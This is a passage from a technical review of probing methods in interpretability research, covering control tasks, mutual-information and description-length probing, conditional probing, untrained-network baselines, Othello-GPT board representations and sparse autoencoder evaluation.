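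That number is accuracy minus chance. The control usefully confirms that the pipeline doesn't leak labels from the training set to the test set, but it can't measure memorisation of recurring items. The mistake does little harm in this study because each image starts from fresh random noise, so the probe has no recurring items to memorise.

*Cosine Misleads* (2026), a study of models that process images and text, gives each test question a random answer from A to D. No question appears in both training and test, so a probe of any capacity should score about 25% on new questions, although the paper says that above-chance accuracy on these labels would come from the probe's capacity. *Refit the Probe* (2026) shuffles whole sequences of labels between input sequences. This preserves whatever a probe can predict from position in the sequence, so it is a somewhat stricter null than shuffling every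 label separately. Accuracy stayed at the level that position alone would give, for instance between 49.8% and 50.2% on a task where that level is 50%.

Shuffling tags token by token would have hidden the main result of the ELMo experiments. A probe trained on shuffled tags can do no better on new sentences than guess the most common tag, which would be right about 13% of the time in the similar dataset that Li and colleagues used. The linear probe and the probe with a hidden layer would then both have had a "selectivity" of about 84, even though the probe with a hidden layer could recall arbitrary labels for 93% of the tokens and the linear probe for 71%.

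## Can information measures replace selectivity?

A researcher who picks the probe with the highest selectivity is picking one that is bad at memorising words. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, object that memorising words is a normal part of knowing a language, and that nobody should weaken a probe on purpose. They treat probing as a way to estimate mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing the activation $R$ reduces uncertainty about the label $T$:

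$$I(T;R) = H(T) - H(T \mid R)$$

$H(T)$ is the entropy of the labels, or the uncertainty about a label before anyone sees the activation. It is 1 bit for a yes-or-no label with equally common classes. $H(T \mid R)$ is the uncertainty that remains for an ideal predictor that uses everything in the activation.

Nobody can measure $H(T \mid R)$ directly, but every probe gives an upper limit. If a probe assigns probability $q$ to the correct label, its loss on that example is $-\log_2 q$ bits. Its expected loss on new examples, the cross-entropy, equals $H(T \mid R)$ plus an error that depends on how far the probe's probabilities are from the true ones. This error is never negative, so apart from chance variation in the test set, a probe can only underestimate the information, and the probe with the lowest loss gives the best estimate. Restricting the probe makes the estimate looser, so Pimentel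 and colleagues recommend the best-performing probe, however complex. Hewitt and Liang asked whether a representation encodes a property or the probe has just learned the task, which Pimentel and colleagues call a false dichotomy.

The data-processing inequality implies that no computation can add information about a label that its input lacked. A network computes its activations from the sentence, so they can't contain more information about grammar than the sentence does. If no two sentences produce the same activations, which is almost certain for vectors of real numbers, the activations contain exactly as much. This argument applies equally to trained and untrained networks. Pimentel and colleagues accept that a perfect probe would reveal facts about language and nothing about the network. That seems a good reason to doubt that probing should measure mutual information.

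### Changing the activation instead of the label

Hewitt and Liang's control task replaces the labels. A control function $c$ replaces the activation with something less informative and keeps the real labels. The information gain is the difference:

$$G = I(T;R) - I(T;c(R)) = H(T \mid c(R)) - H(T \mid R)$$

Pimentel and colleagues replaced each activation with a static vector for the word, which is the same in every sentence, so the gain measures what context adds. They tested multilingual BERT in 11 languages. For each estimate they trained 50 neural-network probes and kept the one with the lowest validation loss. These are some of their results with fastText, a standard set of static vectors, in bits:

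| Language and task | Entropy of the labels | Left by fastText | Left by BERT | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, parts of speech | 3.61 | 0.39 | 0.23 | 0.16 |
| Korean, parts of speech | 3.04 | 0.60 | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| Turkish, parts of speech | 3.03 | 0.23 | 0.36 | −0.13 |
| English, dependency labels | 4.48 | 1.00 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| Turkish, dependency labels | 3.95 | 1.17 | 1.12 | 0.05 |

BERT did better than fastText on parts of speech in only five of the 11 languages, but it did better in all of them on dependency labels, which describe a word's grammatical relation to another word. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that BERT contains at most 12% more information than fastText. That figure is the English gain of 0.55 bits divided by the labels' total entropy. It makes the contribution of context look small, although BERT removed more than half of the uncertainty that fastText left.

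The true gain can't be negative, so the Turkish result must be an estimation error. The BERT activations identify the word, but a probe with 38,000 training tokens learned the tags less well from them than from fastText vectors. So the measured gain depends on how easily a probe can learn from the activations, which mutual information doesn't measure. Pimentel and colleagues acknowledge this and call for a proper definition of "ease of extraction".

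Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, tried to reconcile the two kinds of control. They write a probe's cross-entropy as

$$H(T) - I(T;R) + \text{error}$$

and argue that a low value can come from an informative representation or from a probe that has learned the task well, so Hewitt and Liang's question makes sense after all. But a small error can't bring the loss below $H(T) - I(T;R)$, so no probe can do well without information in the activations. What the formula does show is that a difference between two losses can come from the information or from the quality of the fit.

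Zhu and Rudzicz also derive nearly identical errors for the control-task and control-function criteria. The derivation assumes that control labels are independent of the activations, but Hewitt and Liang's task violates this assumption because the word determines the label and the activation encodes the word. The result therefore applies better to shuffled labels than to control tasks.

Zhu and Rudzicz's experiment gives little support for it either. They trained probes with more than 10,000 settings and ranked them by selectivity and by information gain. They write that the two criteria "highly agree", but the rank correlations were 0.16 for English, 0.09 for French and 0.14 for Spanish. They consider these high because ranking probes by the same criterion, measured in accuracy and then in bits, gave correlations of only 0.06 to 0.18. A more natural reading is that all these rankings are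 unstable, and that a researcher who switches criterion will often choose a different probe.

### The cost of sending the labels

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, offer a way to measure ease of extraction. Imagine that Alice has the activations and the labels, Bob has only the activations, and Alice wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. If both have the same probe, a label to which it gives probability $p$ costs $-\log_2 p$ bits. That is 0.32 bits for a probability of 0.8, 1 bit for 0.5 and 3.3 bits for 0.1. Bob needs the probe as well, and in the online code he trains it himself:

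1. Alice sends a first block of labels without a probe, at $\log_2 K$ bits each for $K$ classes.
2. Alice and Bob each train the same probe, in the same way, on all the labels sent so far.
3. Alice uses that probe to encode the next block, and they return to step 2 until she has sent everything.

If the blocks end at examples $t_1, t_2, \dots, t_S$, and $p_i$ is the probe trained on the first $t_i$ examples, the total is

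$$L = t_1 \log_2 K \;-\; \sum_{i=1}^{S-1}\; \sum_{j=t_i+1}^{t_{i+1}} \log_2 p_i(y_j \mid h_j)$$

In practice, the researcher trains the probe on growing portions of the data and adds up its losses on the portions that follow, without sending anything.

Suppose she does this with her 400 training statements, once with the real labels and once with one random label per city:

| Labels sent | Real labels | Random label per city |
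|---|---|---|
| 1–50 | 50 × 1.0 = 50 bits | 50 × 1.0 = 50 bits |
| 51–100 | 50 × 0.6 = 30 | 50 × 1.0 = 50 |
| 101–200 | 100 × 0.4 = 40 | 100 × 0.7 = 70 |
| 201–400 | 200 × 0.3 = 60 | 200 × 0.3 = 60 |
| Total | 180 | 230 |

By the last block the probe predicts both sets of labels equally well, so its final accuracy might show no difference. The random labels still take 50 more bits to encode because the probe needed more examples to learn them. Researchers often report the compression, which is the code length without a probe (here 400 bits) divided by the code length with one. It is 2.2 for the real labels and 1.7 for the random ones.

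Voita and Titov repeated Hewitt and Liang's part-of-speech experiment on ELMo, using a probe with two hidden layers. Code lengths are in thousands of bits:

| Activations | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, control | Code length, real tags | Code length, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word vectors (layer 0) | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 | 302 |
| Layer 1 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 | 515 |
| Layer 2 | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 | 717 |

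On the word vectors, the probe was more accurate on the arbitrary control tags than on the real ones. This is because the vectors don't depend on the sentence, so a probe can't use them to determine whether "love" is a noun or a verb, whereas each word has only one control tag. Code length still separated the tasks clearly, at 173 for the real tags and 302 for the control tags. Across ten probe settings on the word vectors, accuracy was higher on the control task in eight, but the code was shorter for the real tags in all ten. Changing the random seed could reverse the ranking of layers 1 and 2 by accuracy, but not by code length.

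A second method, the variational code, counts the bits needed to describe the probe's weights and removes unnecessary units. On the word vectors, the probe for real tags was left with 33 and 49 of the 1,000 units in its two hidden layers, and the probe for control tags with 214 and 137. The variational and online codes gave similar totals, but the online code is usually more convenient because it works with any ordinary probe.

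The control task is still necessary when probes are evaluated by code length. The control tags on the word vectors compressed by a factor of 17 simply because words recur, so strong compression alone is not evidence that a representation encodes grammar. Code length also doesn't settle which ELMo layer represents parts of speech better. Layer 1 has the shorter code for real tags, but layer 2 has the larger difference between control and real tags (602 versus 419), the same conflict found between accuracy and selectivity.

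Researchers still use description-length probing. *Probing Subphonemes in Morphology Models* (2025) reports compression scores for phonological features, and *Gender Encoding Patterns in Pretrained Language Model Representations* (2025) uses description length because ordinary probe results depend heavily on hyperparameters. *Preliminary Insights in Chronos Frequency Data Understanding and Reconstruction* (2026) combines it with a control task on Chronos, a time-series model, and predicts that the control labels will not compress at all. That prediction is reasonable only when no item recurs between blocks. Description length has not displaced selectivity and control tasks, which *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of interpretability, still names as examples of the controls that probes need.

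### Usable information

An encrypted message and its plain text have the same mutual information with the message's topic, because someone with unlimited computing power could break the cipher. Yet only the plain text is useful to an ordinary reader. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, capture this difference by restricting the predictor to a family $\mathcal{V}$, such as all linear probes:

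$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(R \to T) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(T) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(T \mid R)$$

Here $H_{\mathcal{V}}(T \mid R)$ is the lowest cross-entropy that any member of the family can reach given the activation, and $H_{\mathcal{V}}(T)$ is the lowest that any member can reach without it. If the family includes every possible predictor, usable information equals mutual information. With a smaller family, computation can increase usable information. For example, when a network rearranges its representation of a sentence so that a linear probe can predict the grammar, linearly usable information goes up even though mutual information doesn't. Usable information therefore gives a precise meaning to Alain and Bengio's finding that later layers of an image classifier were easier for a linear probe to use.

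For numerical targets, the linearly usable information is the best linear R² multiplied by the variance of the target, so anyone who reports a linear probe's held-out R² is already estimating it. The theory's main contribution is making the probe family part of the claim, so that "the network represents latitude" becomes "a linear function of these activations predicts latitude".

### What activations add to a baseline

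Researchers usually train one probe on the activations and another on a baseline, such as static word vectors, then subtract the baseline's score from the first, but the difference can be misleading. Suppose a layer kept the part of speech only for ambiguous words like "love" and discarded everything else about words. Most words aren't ambiguous, so the layer would score worse than the word vectors, even though it contains exactly the information they lack.

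Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, avoid this by giving the probe the baseline $B$ as well. They compare a probe trained on the baseline and the activation together with one trained on the baseline and a vector of zeros:

$$\text{score}([B; R]) - \text{score}([B; 0])$$

With cross-entropy as the score, the difference estimates the usable information that the activations add to the baseline. Hewitt and colleagues used it to return to the question about ELMo's two layers, with linear probes and the word vectors as the baseline. The results are in bits:

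| Property | Separate probes: layer 1 | Layer 2 | Conditional: layer 1 | Layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech, 17 tags | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| Parts of speech, detailed tags | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| Dependency labels | 0.99 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.87 |

Conditioning on the word embeddings removes most of layer 1's advantage for parts of speech. This supports Hewitt and Liang's suspicion that the advantage came largely from easier access to the word itself, but layer 2 still isn't the better layer, despite its higher selectivity. In RoBERTa, part-of-speech information seemed to fade in the deeper layers, but the conditional measure showed that only the part already available from the word embeddings faded. For named entities and sentiment, conditioning didn't change the trends across layers.

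For this kind of question, conditional probing is better than selectivity because it measures what the activations contribute rather than how well a probe can learn arbitrary labels. It needs enough data, because in a small sample the extra weights for the activations can fit noise, which makes the measured contribution too low or even negative.

### Family, sample size and baseline

All of these measures depend on the family of probes. Zhou and Srikumar (2021), in *DIRECTPROBE*, point out that one representation may do best with a linear classifier and another with a neural network. Instead of using classifiers, they propose grouping examples with the same label into clusters that don't overlap those of other labels. If there are as many clusters as labels, a linear classifier can fit the data. Chance is still a problem, however, because with 400 statements in 4,096 dimensions, even randomly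 labeled statements would form two separable clusters.

Regularisation matters even within the linear family, because a confident wrong answer adds many bits to the loss. An unregularised probe that has fitted random labels and gives 99% probability to each of its answers would average a loss of about 3.3 bits per new label, compared with 1 bit for guessing, although accuracy would be 50% in both cases.

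Sample size can reverse a comparison between representations. For example, one representation might take 50 bits to learn from and then 0.3 bits per label, while another takes 500 bits and then 0.1 per label. The first has the shorter code for 1,000 labels (350 bits against 600), but the second has the shorter code for 10,000 (1,500 against 3,050). *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors* (Whitney, Song and colleagues, 2020) makes this criticism of both description length and mutual information as researchers estimate it. It proposes instead measuring how much it takes to learn a predictor with a chosen level of loss. The definition of usable information doesn't involve sample size, but estimates of it depend on sample size, as in the earlier example of models with different widths.

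Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, adapt the online code to fine-tuning, to tell whether it brings out an ability that a language model already had or teaches a new one. They subtract the bits that the final model would need to encode the same number of new labels from the code length. The remainder measures what the model learned that carries over to new data. It is close to zero for purely random labels, but not for random labels that recur. In the example with cities, if both final probes needed 0.25 bits per new label, the remainder would be 80 bits for the real labels and 130 for the memorised ones. A larger remainder means that there was more to learn, not that the representation was better.

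The choice of baseline determines what a positive result means. *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) applied conditional probing to Othello-GPT, a network trained on move sequences from a board game in which players flip each other's discs. The baseline recorded who had placed each disc but ignored all later flips. When the labels were black, white and empty, adding the activations lowered a linear probe's accuracy by 0.001. When they were "mine", "theirs" and empty, from the point of view of the player to move, accuracy rose by 0.18, to 0.99. A nonlinear probe reached 0.89 on the black-and-white labels, well above the best baseline's 0.80, so the activations contained information about flips that a linear probe couldn't use to predict those labels.

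Garg also found that a smaller gain need not mean a worse representation. Small transformers had to combine the results of several studies, and the baseline was the studies' reported sampling variances. When Garg changed the data so that the studies revealed less about how much their true effects varied, the gain in R² from the activations fell from 0.58 to 0.31. But the largest possible gain for a linear probe given the full input also fell, from 0.62 to 0.33, so the activations supplied about 95% of the available gain in both cases. This upper limit is seldom known for language models, so Garg had to set it at perfect prediction when re-examining published probes of those models, which makes the percentages for them only approximate.

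## What does an untrained network tell us?

An untrained-network baseline can show whether training the network had anything to do with a probe's success, which shuffled labels can't. The researcher keeps her 500 statements, their real labels and the architecture, but replaces the learned weights with random ones and records new activations. She then repeats the whole probing procedure, including the choice of layer and penalty. She doesn't have to retrain the network, only run it on the statements again.

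A linear probe on an untrained network usually scores well above chance, and sometimes its score matches the trained network's, as happened with one of the networks in Zare's study of brain recordings.

### How random weights preserve information

Suppose a layer multiplies its input $x$, a vector of $d$ numbers, by a matrix $W$ of random Gaussian weights to produce $m$ outputs, $z = Wx$. If $m$ is at least $d$, then with probability 1 no two inputs give the same output. A linear probe can also do exactly as much with $z$ as with $x$. For any direction $v$ that a probe might use on the input, there is a direction $u$ on the output with $W^\top u = v$, and it gives the same predictions:

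$$u \cdot z = u \cdot Wx = (W^\top u)\cdot x = v \cdot x$$

The layer has mixed the numbers without losing any information. If $m$ is smaller than $d$, it loses some information but approximately preserves the distances between inputs. After rescaling, the squared distance between two inputs typically changes by a fraction $\sqrt{2/m}$, or about 5% for 768 outputs, so two statements that were far apart stay far apart.

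A linear layer can't make anything new available to a linear probe, but a nonlinear step can. The most common one, called ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero. Take the earlier example of a square in which each pair of opposite corners has its own label, so that no line can separate the labels. If the coordinates $x_1$ and $x_2$ of the corners are 0 or 1, a unit that computes $\text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1)$ is active only at the corner (1, 1), and the combination

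$$x_1 + x_2 - 2\,\text{ReLU}(x_1+x_2-1)$$

is 0 at two opposite corners and 1 at the other two. A random layer is unlikely to contain exactly this unit. With hundreds of random units to choose from, however, a probe can usually find a weighted sum that does the same job.

This happened with the handwritten digits mentioned at the start. Alain and Bengio used a small image network with two convolutional layers, which apply the same small filter across the whole image, followed by two ordinary layers. They put a probe before and after every step. In the untrained network, the largest part of the fall in error from 8% to 2% came at the first ReLU, as expected, because a convolution is linear.

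In a transformer, the residual stream makes word identity even easier to preserve, because the current word's vector is still part of the running sum many layers later. Attention with small random weights is close to uniform, so each position receives roughly the average of all the positions it can attend to. An untrained transformer's activation is therefore something like the word's own vector plus a rough average of its context.

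If a researcher then averages the activations over a sentence, the result is close to a word count. Let $c_v$ be the number of times word $v$ occurs in a sentence of $T$ words, and let $e_v$ be its random vector. Ignoring the changes made by the layers, the average activation and the probe's output are

$$\bar h \approx \frac{1}{T}\sum_v c_v\, e_v, \qquad w\cdot \bar h \approx \frac{1}{T}\sum_v c_v\,(w\cdot e_v)$$

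The probe gives each word a score, $w \cdot e_v$, and averages the scores. With only 768 weights, it can't set the scores of 30,000 words independently. But it can do fairly well on film reviews by giving "wonderful" a high score and "awful" a low one, which is why a probe on a random BERT scored above chance on sentiment.

### Untrained LSTMs and the amount of probe data

A trained network's apparent advantage over an untrained one can depend heavily on how many examples the probe is trained on. Zhang and Bowman (2018), in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, studied LSTMs, recurrent networks that process a sentence word by word, updating a running state. They trained some to predict the next word and others to translate, predict neighbouring sentences or reproduce their input, and left two untrained. Their probes had one hidden layer and predicted parts of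 speech and supertags. Each of the 1,327 supertags describes how a word combines with its neighbours, for example whether a verb takes an object.

Their simplest baseline ignores context and gives each word the tag it most often had in the probe's training data. The table compares it with the first recurrent layer of the better untrained network and of a language model trained in both directions on 63 million sentences:

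| Tags | Share of probe data | Most frequent tag | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 100% | 89.9% | 93.8% | 96.7% |
| Parts of speech | 10% | 88.6% | 90.6% | 96.0% |
| Parts of speech | 1% | 81.8% | 74.5% | 94.8% |
| Supertags | 100% | 71.6% | 85.4% | 93.0% |
| Supertags | 10% | 68.3% | 77.0% | 90.1% |
| Supertags | 1% | 62.3% | 62.0% | 83.9% |

When the probe was trained on all its data, the untrained LSTM came within 3 points of the trained one on parts of speech and within 8 on supertags. It also beat the most-frequent-tag baseline by 14 points on supertags, so its random layer must have passed on useful information about the surrounding words. Networks trained to reproduce their input scored lower than the untrained one on both tasks. A language model that had processed 63 million sentences from left to right reached 84.9% on supertags, slightly less than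 the untrained network, which reads each sentence in both directions, so by this measure access to the following words helped more than training.

With 1% of the probe data, or about 400 sentences, the differences between trained and untrained networks grew to 20 points or more. The untrained network fell below the baseline that ignores context, clearly for parts of speech and slightly for supertags.

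Zhang and Bowman suspected that a probe with plenty of data can memorise combinations of neighbouring words and their tags. To test this, they trained classifiers to identify the word a fixed number of positions away, choosing among about 1,000 moderately common words. The untrained networks did better than every trained one, so easier access to neighbouring words can't explain why the trained networks are better at tagging. Hewitt and Liang later made a similar argument about ELMo's second layer, but the tagging advantage is much larger in Zhang and Bowman's experiments, at least when the probe has little data.

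Comparing trained and untrained networks at a single sample size is a poor measure of what training contributed, because probes on both may score near the maximum when labels are plentiful. Repeating the comparison with a tenth and a hundredth of the probe data takes little extra work, and the online code described in the previous section does something similar.

Earlier work had found that probes predict parts of speech better from the first layer of a translation network than from the second. Zhang and Bowman found the same order in untrained networks, with accuracies of roughly 94% and 90%. At least part of the difference therefore seems to come from the architecture rather than from anything the network learned about language.

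### The contribution of pretrained word vectors

Randomising every weight removes the effects of training the network along with those of any earlier training that supplied the word vectors. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* separates these two sources. Its networks learned to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and its probes, again with a hidden layer, predicted the tense of the main verb and whether the subject and object were singular or plural.

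After training only on past-tense sentences, which made tense useless for the task, one LSTM's sentence vectors gave 82.8% accuracy on tense. After training on the same amount of varied text, they gave 82.9%. But all these networks had started with GloVe vectors, a standard set of word vectors that someone else had trained on other text. Ravichander and colleagues therefore trained the networks again from random word vectors, which they allowed to change during training:

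| Property (chance is 50%) | LSTM, GloVe | LSTM, random start | Sum of word vectors, GloVe | Sum of word vectors, random start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tense | 82.5% | 61.4% | 83.7% | 60.1% |
| Subject number | 76.5% | 67.7% | 76.9% | 67.0% |
| Object number | 72.3% | 63.9% | 75.4% | 64.7% |

Without GloVe, the LSTM lost about two-thirds of its margin above chance on tense, and between a third and two-fifths on the other properties. As the right-hand columns show, a model that only adds up word vectors matched or beat the LSTM when both used GloVe, so hardly any of the LSTM's score on these tasks depended on processing words in order.

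Even from a random start, the properties remained decodable when the task didn't require them, at 63.1% for tense compared with 63.8% after training on varied text. It is unclear how decodable they would be in an entirely untrained network, because the task had still shaped these vectors. Random vectors for words such as "were" and "these" would probably account for some of the decodability.

A synthetic experiment in the same paper trained networks to decide whether two strings of letters began with the same letter, with the letter "c" inserted into half of the strings at random. Probes detected the "c" well above chance, even though it was irrelevant to the task, but they were less accurate when the network had fewer hidden units. Training apparently does little to remove irrelevant information from a network with spare capacity.

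### Choosing what to randomise

"Untrained" can refer to several different baselines, and each one supports a different conclusion:

| What the researcher randomises | What stays the same | What a higher score for the trained network suggests |
|---|---|---|
| All weights | The architecture and the text | Some part of training made the property easier to predict |
| All weights except the word vectors | The learned word vectors as well | The trained layers keep or add more than random layers do |
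| The order of the weights within each matrix | The values of the weights | The arrangement of the weights matters, not only their size |
| One block of layers | All the other layers | What that block learned matters |

The untrained ELMo layer in Hewitt and Liang's experiments belongs in the second row because it received learned word vectors. These vectors already contain a good deal of information, so this baseline is normally harder to beat than a fully randomised network when testing claims about grammar or knowledge in the later layers.

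The third option is to shuffle the entries of each trained weight matrix, or draw new ones with the same mean and variance. This controls for the size of the weights, which training changes along with their arrangement. A newly initialised network may have such small weights that its attention is almost uniform, so it mixes words much less selectively than any trained network would. If a probe does better on the trained network, that might then show only that larger weights mix words in more varied ways. Shuffling or redrawing also scrambles the word vectors if the researcher includes them, so she has to decide separately whether to do so. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, a study of sparse autoencoders, compares multiple ways of randomising a network for this kind of reason, since a result that depends on the scheme is hard to attribute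 to training in general.

The scale of the activations also affects the probe. If the random network's activations are ten times smaller, their squared singular values are a hundred times smaller, and the same ridge penalty constrains the probe far more. The baseline then looks weak only because its activations are small. Tuning the penalty separately for each network solves this.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists further options, including partially trained versions of the network, which can show when during training a property becomes decodable. It also suggests randomly rotating the activations, which takes little compute but is useless for an ordinary ridge probe. If the same matrix rotates every activation, the best probe rotates with it and makes identical predictions, so every rotated score equals the real one and the p-value is always 1. Random rotations are more useful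 for testing claims about individual neurons, because a rotation mixes the neurons' activations together.

### Twenty random networks

The paper also turns the untrained network into a formal test. It counts how many random networks score at least as well as the trained one and computes the p-value in the same way as for a permutation test. The original version of December 2025 used 20 random networks for each of three tasks. A revision of November 2026 used 100 and came to the same three conclusions:

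| Task | Network | Weights randomised | Layers that beat the random networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews | BERT | All | None |
| Parts of speech | BERT | All | Middle layers only |
| Latitude and longitude of places | Pythia-160m, a small language model | All except the word vectors | Late layers |

Every layer of the trained BERT did well on sentiment compared with random guessing, with large effect sizes. With a different null baseline, there was no detectable effect.

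With 20 random networks, the trained network's result is significant at the 5% level only if it beats all 20. Suppose a trained layer scores higher than 97% of all random networks would. The chance that it beats 20 in a row is $0.97^{20}$, or 54%, so the test would miss this layer almost half the time. With 100 random networks, the trained layer can lose to as many as four and still be significant at the 5% level, and the chance of detecting it rises to about 82%. The negative result for sentiment is therefore considerably more reliable in the revision. Even 100 random networks are too few to correct for testing many layers. BERT has 12 layers plus its word vectors, and a Bonferroni correction for 13 tests would require at least 259 random networks.

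The sentiment result doesn't show that BERT lacks information about sentiment. The researchers averaged the activations over each sentence, which suits a random network because word counts alone predict sentiment fairly well. They used 1,000 sentences with ten-fold cross-validation, so each probe had 900 training examples for BERT's 768 dimensions. Unless the regularization penalty is well chosen, a probe of this size fits a lot of noise, which can hide a real difference between two networks. The trained network's advantage also grew steadily in the later layers, though it never became significant.

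The part-of-speech result is harder to reconcile with Zhang and Bowman's. Both studies trained probes on few sentences, about 450 for BERT and 400 for the LSTMs. Yet the trained LSTM scored 20 points higher than the untrained one, while the early and late layers of BERT were not distinguishable from random. The studies differ in architecture, probe and text, and neither shows which of these matters. The BERT result is therefore not enough to conclude that training contributes little to the early and late layers of language models in general.

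For place coordinates, the learned word vectors give an R² of about 0.45, and random layers reduce this to 0.38. The revision corrects the first figure from about 0.12, which contradicted the original version's description of a decrease. The second untrained LSTM layer was also worse than the first, so a fair comparison uses the same layer in both networks.

The late layers of the trained Pythia model scored about 25 standard deviations above the random ones, though the paper describes the improvement as slight. The standard deviation measures only how much the random networks differ from one another. They differ very little because they all start from the same word vectors and process the same place names, so even a small improvement in R² can amount to many standard deviations.

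It also concludes that the model learns to encode space beyond what the word vectors contain, which doesn't follow from this comparison alone. A late layer with an R² of 0.42 would beat random layers at 0.38 but still be worse than the word vectors at 0.45. It would preserve more of the geographic information in the word vectors than random layers do, without adding any. The stronger conclusion requires the late layers to beat the word vectors themselves. That comparison also matters for the better-known claims about maps inside language models.

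### Black, white, mine and yours

A probe can also fail to beat an untrained network by much when the trained network represents the property almost perfectly. The clearest example comes from Othello-GPT, the network trained on sequences of moves in a board game. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, gave an 8-layer transformer 20 million random but legal games as lists of squares, without the rules or any picture of the board. Its top prediction for the next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% for the untrained network. To find out whether it tracked the position, they trained probes to predict whether each square was black, white or empty. The ranges cover all eight layers:

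| Probe | Error, random network | Error, trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 26.7–28.9% | 20.4–23.1% |
| One hidden layer | 25.4–26.4% | 1.7–11.3% |

Always answering "empty" gives an error of 47%. Probes on the random network did better, so even that network preserved a good deal of information about the moves. Training the network reduced the linear probes' error by only five to seven percentage points. Li and colleagues called this improvement marginal and concluded that if the network represented the board, it did not do so in a simple linear form.

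The earlier study had chosen the wrong labels for a linear probe. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) used the same trained network but labelled each disc by whether it belonged to the player whose turn it was. Linear probes for "mine", "yours" and "empty" were up to 99.6% accurate, while the earlier study's linear probes for "black", "white" and "empty" never exceeded 75%.

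The two sets of labels contain the same information for anyone who knows whose turn it is, but a linear probe can't convert one into the other. Let $c$ be $+1$ for a black disc, $-1$ for a white disc and $0$ for an empty square. Let $s$ be $+1$ when it is black's turn and $-1$ when it is white's. The label relative to the player is then

$$m = s\,c, \qquad\text{and so}\qquad c = s\,m$$

To get the colour from $m$, a probe has to multiply it by $s$, and a linear probe can only add. Since the players alternate, $m$ has the same sign as $c$ on about half of the moves and the opposite sign on the rest, so $m$ by itself is no help in predicting colour. This is the problem of the square's opposite corners again. Empty squares are the same under both labellings, which explains why the linear probe still did better than chance. If it recognised all the empty squares, about 53% of the total, and guessed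 the colour of the others, its accuracy would be

$$0.53 + \frac{0.47}{2} \approx 0.77$$

This is close to what both studies found for the trained network.

Labelling discs as the current player's or the opponent's also fits the task better. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) points out that the network predicts moves for black and white in turn, and that whether a move is legal depends only on which discs belong to the player and which to the opponent. A researcher who thinks of the board as black and white would have no particular reason to try these labels.

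Interventions confirmed that the network uses this representation. Nanda and colleagues pushed the activations along the probe's directions to change the owner of one disc, then compared the network's predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions contained 0.10 errors on average, down from 2.72 without the push. A more complicated method based on a nonlinear probe did about as well. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models of different designs on the game and found that they had learned very similar features of the board.

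The high accuracy with the new labels needs its own untrained baseline, but the published one is not very useful. Nanda and colleagues report that a linear probe on a random network reached only 34–37%. Picking the most common colour for each square at each point in the game gives 61.8%, so the probe seems to have failed to learn even the simplest regularities. Its accuracy is also far below the 71–73% that linear probes reached on Li and colleagues' random network, so the two baselines are not comparable. A better reference point is Garg's baseline from the previous section, which ignores flips and reached about 81% on "mine" and "theirs". The trained network's 99% is still well above that, but by a much smaller margin than over 37%.

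Li and colleagues' results strongly suggested that the linear probe had missed something. Adding a hidden layer to the probe reduced the error on the trained network to 1.7% at the best layer but hardly changed it on the random one. The probe's extra capacity can't explain that difference, because the probe on the random network had it too. A researcher whose linear probe does barely better on a trained network than on an untrained one can run the same check before concluding that the property is missing. If the hidden layer helps much only on the trained network, she should look for a different way to label the data.

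## Do sparse autoencoder features do better than random ones?

A linear probe can only test a property that someone has thought to label. In the Othello experiments, researchers first probed for "black" and "white" and missed "mine" and "yours". Researchers train a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on activations alone, without labels, and can then search the thousands of features it produces for meaningful ones. Among so many features, some will probably look meaningful whatever the network has learned, so SAE features need null baselines as much as probes do.

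### From an activation to thousands of features

An SAE has an encoder, which turns an activation $h$ into a list of feature values $z$, and a decoder, which tries to rebuild the activation from them:

$$z = f(W_{\text{enc}}h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat h = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_j z_j\, d_j$$

Each feature $j$ has its own direction $d_j$, and $z_j$ is the amount of that direction in the reconstruction. The function $f$ sets most of the values to zero. In the common TopK design, it keeps only the $k$ largest. Training adjusts the encoder and decoder to bring $\hat h$ close to $h$. An SAE has many more features than the activation has dimensions. One SAE discussed below has 73,728 features for 2,304 dimensions, with about 160 active at a time.

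Researchers usually judge an SAE by explained variance, the share of the variance in the activations that its reconstruction captures. A high value doesn't show that the SAE has found the right features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) trained four SAE designs on artificial activations built from 3,200 known directions. Three of the designs explained about 67% of the variance but found almost none of the directions (one design found three). The fourth, TopK, found 99.9%. When some directions occurred far more often than others, which is more realistic, all four explained 71% of the variance, but TopK found only 43% of the directions and the others 7–9%.

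Another problem with real activations is that a single direction can account for nearly all the variance. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) trained SAEs on the language model Qwen-2.5-7B that explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance outside that one direction.

Sparse probing tests whether individual features match a concept. In the version used by Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, a set of standard tests for SAEs, the steps are:

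1. Run labelled texts through the network and the SAE, and average each feature's value over the tokens of each text.
2. For every feature, compare the average value on positive examples with the average on negative ones.
3. Keep the $k$ features with the largest differences, where $k$ is 1, 2 or 5.
4. Train a logistic regression on those features alone and score it on held-out texts.

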